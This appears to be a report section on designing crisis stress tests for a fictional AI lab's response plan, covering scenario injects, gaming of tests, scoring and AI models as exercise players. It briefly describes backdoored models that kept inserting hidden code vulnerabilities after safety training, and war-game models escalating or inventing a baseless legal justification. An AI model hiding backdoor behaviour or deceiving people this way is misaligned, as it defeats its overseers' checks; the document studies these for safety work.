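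Even scripted runs are only roughly comparable. Smith and colleagues made small changes to "Robot Insurgency" between runs to sharpen the discussion. The groups were also very different. In one, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while another consisted of eleven current or former government officials. If these two groups had disagreed, nobody could have said whether experience or the changes were responsible. All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, and this agreement is more convincing because the groups were so different.

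Repeating a script many times also takes a lot of people's time. In a third *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) needed 119 participants for ten exercises on an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. Northmoor has one safety officer and two deputies, and after the first run they all know what is coming. A lab can therefore mostly compare results between years or between shocks, and it should be careful with those comparisons.

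The best argument for free play is Danielsson and Shin's warning that reactions in markets can do more damage than the shock itself. That warning applies to some of Northmoor's shocks more than others. In S2, the speed of copying and the time needed to set up the model are technical facts, and letting a player change them would only make the test arbitrary. In S5, the other labs' responses to the rival's release matter most, so a person should play each of those labs, with a goal and a budget but no prepared lines. In S6, which falls in between, the control team fixes the order and its deadline, and someone who has worked in government plays the official who answers questions about it.

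Northmoor can get some of both by fixing the first shock and the technical facts, then letting people play everyone who reacts. The control team should write down each ruling, such as that a hosting company takes three hours to check a signed letter, along with the reason for it, and reuse it in later runs unless the team finds a better estimate. Otherwise one facilitator may allow an hour and another a day, and the results will seem to reflect differences between teams. If free play turns up an important reaction, such as the warning to the thieves, the designer can add it to next year's script. RAND plans to vary a script deliberately. In future runs of "Robot Insurgency", players may have the means to identify the attacker quickly, which would show how much that helps.

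### Faults in the injects, and how they show

Suppose the nine o'clock report had the heading "Possible theft of weights" and included the hosting company's phone number. The players would call the number and be pleased with how quickly they had reacted. When an inject gives away the answer like this, the players ask no questions and their first action repeats the wording of the message. The designer can prevent this by including only what the sender would know at that time. For example, a traffic monitor shows how much data has left the building and where it went, but not why.

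Sometimes players dispute the premise. For example, the head of security explains that her decoy files would have caught the transfer, two engineers join in, and twenty minutes later nobody has made a decision. The clearest sign of a dispute like this is that players discuss the scenario instead of what to do. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, recommends anticipating how players may respond and removing any ambiguity about the rules of the game. In S2 the designer has already done some of this by choosing a thief whom Northmoor's own security plan doesn't cover. If the head of security still objects, the facilitator can ask her to write the objection down and promise her that the group will discuss it at four o'clock. If she is right, the designer should correct the scenario before the next run.

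A similar-looking argument is healthy if it takes place inside the scenario. Players might disagree about whether the transfer was a theft or a backup, for example, as real staff would. The European officials who debated whether they were facing a national crisis were having this kind of argument, and they learned from it that they needed thresholds. The facilitator should let such a debate run and record how long it takes.

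Too many events at once can make an exercise exciting but nearly impossible to learn from. The players answer the latest message, forget the one before, and leave the boxes for actual times empty. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an April 2025 exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI by China. That may be a good way to introduce people to the subject, which was part of the aim, but in a test of one lab's plan it would be hard to tell which development caused the players to fail. A reasonable rule is to hold each inject until the players have dealt with the last one or its deadline has passed. If overload itself is the shock, the designer should choose it deliberately and count the unanswered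 messages.

A control team that rescues the players is harder to spot, because it usually means well. Its members work with the players and don't enjoy watching them fail. For example, when nobody has signed the required letter by noon, the colleague playing the duty manager might accept an email instead. If outsiders become more helpful as the players get into trouble, the control team is probably rescuing them. To prevent this, the designer can fix the outsiders' conditions in advance, so that the duty manager never acts without a signed letter.

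Contingency injects can also turn into rescues. In the manual, they give players another chance to meet the objectives, which makes sense in training. In a stress test, the hint at 10:15 is there so the rest of the day can go ahead. Before delivering it, the control team should therefore record that nobody had called the hosting company. Otherwise, the report may show that the players called at 10:20 without mentioning the hint that prompted them.

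Finally, some shocks sound serious but don require a decision. Players can respond to "Another lab has reported a security incident" by saying they would monitor, review or coordinate, which gives the facilitator nothing to follow up on. The scenario would unfold the same way if they did nothing. The entry should name a person, a choice and a deadline, and waiting should have a bad consequence. In S2, if the players wait, the thieves have a working model at one o'clock.

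The designer can catch most of these faults in a rehearsal, which the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* also recommends. For Northmoor, the designer only needs to read the entries aloud to two colleagues who won't be playing and ask what they would do after each one. One of them may well ask who sees the traffic report if the analyst is off sick.

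## Keeping the test from being easy to pass

Northmoor's designer works for the people being tested. The head of security has already asked for a milder theft, the chief executive would like to drop the government order (S6), and either of them could block the designer's next promotion. The designer can make the test easy without cheating, for instance by starting at level 1 instead of level 2.

### Who chooses the shocks

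The best-known case of organisers making a plan's test easier to pass is Millennium Challenge, an American war game of 2002 that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them, and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise missile attack. The organisers refloated the ships, which was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the later stages. But they also restricted how Van Riper could fight from then on, and he gave up his command in protest. With those restrictions in place, an American victory was only weak evidence that the American plan would work.

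Micah Zenko tells this story in *Red Team* (2015), a book on people whose job is to challenge their own organisation. He concludes that the boss has to want the criticism and be willing to act on it. The critics should be independent enough to be objective but close enough to know how the place works. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on red teaming adds that findings must reach the decision-maker early enough to change the decision.

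At Northmoor, the chief executive could show support by signing a page of rules before seeing any shock. Under those rules, the designer may read the working procedures, interview anyone, and run any shock that meets the written requirements for coverage and severity. If the chief executive later vetoes a shock, the board receives the reason in writing.

Bank supervisors leave less to goodwill. In CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, and TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank followed with in 2018, testers attack a bank's live systems. A test under the European scheme goes roughly like this:

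1. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack this particular bank, and how, and proposes scenarios.
2. A handful of bank staff who know about the test choose several of them, and the supervising authority has to agree.
3. Testers spend about three months trying to break in, while the bank's defenders don't know that it is a test.
4. Both sides go through what happened, and the bank draws up a plan of repairs.

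If the testers get stuck, the insiders may help them past an obstacle and record that help, much as Northmoor's control team records its hints. One scenario may also be forward-looking, with no known attacker behind it, so the test can include an unprecedented shock.

The bank chooses from a list that somebody else wrote, and it can't quietly drop the worst item. Northmoor has no supervisor to enforce this, but a board member who isn't a player could. The intelligence firm would also need a wider brief than banks give it, because firms that study attackers will find thefts and break-ins but probably won't suggest that a reporting law might disappear.

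### Reviewers inside and outside a lab

Anthropic's stress-testing team has a different job from Northmoor's designer. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk from before version 3 of the company's policy, its leader describes the team as a "second line of defense". Other staff evaluate a model and build its safeguards. The team then looks for flaws in their reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. So the team tests the argument that a model is safe, and the talk doesn't mention testing how the company would respond to a theft or a resignation.

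Such a team has excellent access and limited independence, since its members work for the people whose decisions they criticise. Outside reviewers usually have the opposite problem. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way of counting both when adding up the expert hours spent attacking a model. Each evaluator's hours *h* are multiplied by a weight for independence, *ι*, and another for access, *α*:

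total = Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*

Full access to the model's internals has *α* = 1, and access only through the public interface has *α* = 0.2. Mehta acknowledges that these values are placeholders, but the multiplication makes sense. Forty hours by a fully independent outsider count as 8 with public access and 40 with full access. Forty hours by employees with full access count as 12 if their independence is worth 0.3.

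To check a stress test, reviewers need the full list of candidate shocks, the reasons for dropping any, the injects (events fed to participants during the exercise) and the control team's log. A reviewer who gets only the final report can check little about how the test was designed or run.

Giving a reviewer good access may not help anyone else. METR's staff saw evidence inside Anthropic in 2026 that the company then removed from the public version of their assessment. Some removals are unavoidable, because an account of how a lab failed to stop a thief would help other thieves. Northmoor could at least let its reviewer say publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion.

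### Should the people under test see the shocks first?

Banks in the United States have gained considerable influence over their own stress test. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on each year's scenarios before using them. It adopted the change in September 2026.

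The banks' case is mostly about fairness. The test helps set how much capital each bank must hold, so one commenter argued that its models and scenarios have the force of law and that the public therefore has a right to comment on them. Trade groups had sued the Fed over this in December 2024. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of their complaint. ABA Banking Journal reported that she objected to large year-to-year swings in results and to the lack of any "meaningful appeals process". The Fed also argued that banks can plan better and lend more when they understand their requirements.

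The Fed expects the new rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. One of the rules, in force from 2028, averages each bank's last two results, and a little algebra suggests that this could do most of the work. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the results of three successive years. Without averaging, the requirement changes by *x*₃ − *x*₂ in the third year. With averaging, it changes by

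(*x*₃ + *x*₂)/2 − (*x*₂ + *x*₁)/2 = (*x*₃ − *x*₁)/2

If the yearly results are independent and equally variable, the typical size of this change is exactly half what it was.

Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) describes five comments on the 2026 scenarios. One commenter tried to reproduce the hypothetical fall in national output and got about 4.1 percent instead of the published 4.8. The Fed had left some steps out of its documentation and then added them. A commenter also found a plus sign in an equation that should have been a minus, although the Fed had used the correct sign in its calculations.

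Critics mainly fear that banks will adjust their balance sheets to suit the test. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," Senator Elizabeth Warren said in a remark reported by Banking Dive. Barr, the governor who voted against the change, expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to buy temporary protection that they couldn't keep up in a real crisis. If many banks buy the same assets, the test itself creates a new danger. He also expects banks to neglect their own risk models, leaving everyone dependent on the Fed's models and exposed to the risks those models miss.

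It is too early to say whether they are right. Banks' capital fell unusually little in the June 2026 test, the first whose scenario banks could comment on beforehand. But Barr had already called that scenario mild when the Fed proposed it, before any comments came in. His prediction that the process would make the tests stagnate has slightly more evidence behind it. In February the Fed kept banks' capital requirements at their old levels while it revised the test. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' current risks.

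### What carries over to a lab

The legal argument hardly applies to Northmoor, because its result doesn't determine what the company may do. If a regulator used such tests to block a release, though, labs would have as good a claim to a hearing as the banks. The argument about swings is weaker still. A lab that passed last year and failed this year needs to know that it failed, and averaging the two results would hide the failure.

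Slowness is another argument against a public comment round. The Fed took more than three months to finalise its proposed 2026 scenarios, and in that time Anthropic has gone through two or three versions of its policy. Mehta similarly says that AI cycles last weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. He adds that nobody can audit a lab's safety the way an accountant audits a bank's capital, which makes a plan fitted to the test harder to recognise.

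The critics' argument carries over, with one qualification. Advance notice is harmful when the easiest way to pass the test doesn't help with similar events. If the head of security hears that S2 is coming and only finds the home number of the one duty manager in the script, Northmoor gains nothing. If she instead arranges emergency contacts at every large hosting company, she has still prepared for the test, but Northmoor is safer for it.

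Northmoor can therefore publish the method and withhold the shocks. Before the exercise, anybody may see and criticise:

- the six assumptions and the grid of candidate shocks;
- the severity ladders;
- the scoring rules;
- the control team's standing rulings, such as how long a hosting company takes to check a letter.

The players don't learn beforehand which shock they will face, at what level, or on which day. This is fairly easy to arrange because several shocks in the grid strain the plan in the same way. S2 covers four ways of losing the weights, and S1 covers five ways of misjudging a model. If the designer draws one of each at random, there are 20 possible pairs. A team that has rehearsed only one version of each has a 5 percent chance of facing that pair, but a team that has fixed the underlying problems should cope with any of them. The designer can leave the result of the draw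 in a sealed envelope with the outside reviewer, so that nobody can make the test easier later without being detected.

Barr points out that the Fed can't "un-disclose" a model. A lab that is unsure whether to publish a shock should therefore wait, since it can always publish it next year.

Barr's own alternative for banks was to separate capital levels from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). A lab could borrow that too. Managers will press for an easy test if their bonuses depend on passing, but nobody will fix the problems it reveals if nothing depends on the exercise. A reasonable middle course is to hold managers responsible for the repairs without rewarding them for the score.

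### Deciding what counts as a pass

After a bad day, players can nearly always find a sense in which they did well. They communicated openly, or they learned a lot. The designer should write down the criteria beforehand and give them to whoever will do the scoring. For S2 at level 2, they might look like this, with an invented result in the last column:

| Question | Criterion, written in advance | Result |
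|---|---|---|
| Did the harm stop? | No attacker is using the model at nine the next morning | Pass: the host switched the machine off at 22:00 |
| How long did the decision take? | Somebody signs the host's letter before 13:00, when the thieves' copy starts running | Fail: 15:10 |
| Who had authority? | The signer can point to the line in the plan that allows it | Fail: the chief executive signed, but no line covers it |
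| Which clause did they use? | Each major action follows a clause that the players can name | Fail: nobody opened the plan until 14:20 |
| Which assumption failed? | A2 fails by design, and any other failure is a finding | A3 failed too |

Northmoor would have passed if judged on the first row alone. Going by the other rows, capable people seem to have made up for a poor plan, and that may not happen on a night when the chief executive is on a plane.

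A team can decide quickly but badly, so the designer should also list in advance the actions that would count as mistakes at each stage. For example, if the odds of a theft are 20 percent and the players shut down every server at 9:05, they are probably wrong. Mehta suggests measuring how long staff take to sort an incident by urgency, how many of the recommended countermeasures they adopt, how long an intruder stays inside, and how good the disclosure is. The first three are easy to read off a log. Disclosure quality needs a definition, for example that a warning names the affected software and gives one thing to do tonight. Two people who didn't play can score the log separately, and wherever they disagree, the criterion was too vague.

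### Running a plan that ought to fail

To check that the test separates good plans from bad ones, the designer can run the same exercise on a deliberately damaged plan. Anthropic's stress-testing team does something similar with models, building in known flaws and then checking whether the usual safety methods deal with them. In one study, models built to write hidden vulnerabilities into code when told it was the following year kept doing so after further safety training. The researchers could tell that the training had failed because they had planted the flaw themselves.

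For Northmoor, the designer might delete the sentence that names who may order a withdrawal. The company's own managers would supply the missing name from memory, so the players have to be people who know only the document they are given, perhaps staff from another lab. They shouldn't know which version of it they have.

If the damaged plan does as well as the real one, the shock may have been too easy or too hard to reveal a difference between them. The players may also have ignored the plan and improvised, so that the exercise tested them instead. Anyone reading the log should be able to tell which of these happened.

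Human players are scarce, so this check can detect only large differences. Suppose three of four groups pass with the real plan and one of four passes with the damaged plan. If the plan made no difference and chance alone distributed the four passes among the eight groups, the real plan would still get three or more of them in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24 percent. If all four groups passed with the real plan and none with the damaged one, the figure would be 1 in 70. The designer should therefore damage the plan severely. Each run also needs new players who don't know what is coming.

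### Whether exercises improve anything

There is little evidence that exercises improve how organisations perform in a real emergency. A 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises by Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally felt better informed and more confident, but few studies had followed an organisation into a later crisis. An older review of hospital training for mass-casualty incidents, by Hsu and colleagues (2004), found some support for drills and called for more rigorous studies. Stronger evidence is hard to get because disasters are rare and researchers cannot assign them at random.

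Simulated attacks are easier to study when they happen often. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Training the people who fell for them lowered the failure rate by only about 1.7 percent. The study tested individual habits, so it provides little evidence about whether a lab can repair a missing clause. But it does suggest that people can go through a realistic simulated attack, receive a lesson afterwards, and still behave much as they did before.

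The evidence is stronger for the discussion after an exercise. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from studies of *debriefs*, in which people review what they did and plan changes, and found that debriefs improved performance by roughly 25 percent on average. If Northmoor has six hours, it would do better to play for four and discuss for two than to play for all six.

Exercises can still be used to find faults. Northmoor learns from its exercise that nobody is authorized to sign the host's letter, whether or not anyone gets better at handling crises. But the evidence is a reason to doubt claims that holding exercises makes a lab prepared.

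### AI systems as players

AI players could solve the shortage of people. Suppose Northmoor has language models play S2 with each version of the plan 200 times, and the real plan passes 130 times and the damaged one 90 times. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 30, so the test can distinguish the two plans, at least when models play it. Whether it can also distinguish them when Northmoor's managers play depends on how closely the models resemble the managers.

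Language models may behave differently from one another in the same role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with a deadline, Claude won 33 percent and GPT-5.2 won 75 percent. A designer who used one model and one kind of scenario would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both. None of the models ever chose to back down, whatever the pressure, though real leaders sometimes do. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts.

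The rules of a war game may affect its outcome as much as the choice of model does. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. Payne had seen tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from his in at least two ways. Their players could propose any move, while his chose from a menu, and their players at first had no set goal. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

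An AI system can also play the opponent while people play themselves. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO attachés and military representatives. Its quick answers kept up the pressure, and it was good at dividing the allies. For example, it invented a legal justification that was baseless but plausible enough to start an argument about how to respond. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured, though some of that caution came from the designers, who had included a penalty for escalation in its instructions. Participants also noticed that it kept raising the pressure whatever NATO did.

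For Northmoor, this suggests using AI players to find faults in an exercise before people spend a day on it. A few hundred runs might turn up an unexpected move, such as a thief answering Northmoor's complaint with a forged court order. Models could also play the rival labs in S5, as long as each lab has a written goal and the designer tries at least two models. Models are a poor guide to how long a tired manager will hesitate before waking the chief executive. All the models in these studies are out of date by now, so exactly how each one behaved matters less than the finding that they differed.

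### After the exercise

Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus that produced 22 useful lessons. Most of their value was lost because the government was slow to act on them. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, it had dealt with only eight, according to the National Audit Office.

A list of lessons needs names and dates. If Northmoor runs S2 on 10 February 2027, its list might begin like this:

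| What went wrong | Repair | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could promise to cover the host's losses | The plan lets the head of security promise up to $1 million | Chief lawyer | 24 February | Another "host" rings on a Saturday and asks for a different guarantee |
| The plan told staff to delete the stolen model's weights | After a theft, Northmoor keeps one sealed copy | Safety officer | 10 March | New players get the clause and a theft, and explain what they would delete |
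| The security firm's warning sat in customer support for 40 minutes | Support rings the engineer on duty about any report of an attack | Head of support | 17 February | A test warning arrives at three in the morning on a public holiday |

The owner of each repair should be somebody who can make the change alone, because a group such as the leadership team will take too long to decide. Each retest takes minutes and should be run by somebody other than the owner. It differs a little from the original test so that people can't pass by remembering the answer. On the due dates, the board gets the list of repairs, including those that haven't been made.

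This list is also an outsider's best evidence of whether the exercise was serious. A lab that reports no failures may have an excellent plan, but it should be able to say how severe a shock would break it. A test that changed no clause of the plan is also suspicious, because even a good plan should need some correction in a field that moves this fast. Bao reported that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, called the bank test an increasingly hollow exercise when the new rules passed. He wanted supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses and press for fixes.

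A lab can have good reason to repeat a shock, because a retest needs the old problem. But it is a bad sign if the lab only runs last year's shocks at last year's levels and reports an improvement. If Northmoor passes S2 at level 2 in 2028, it should go straight on to level 3, in which the thieves have had the model for a week.
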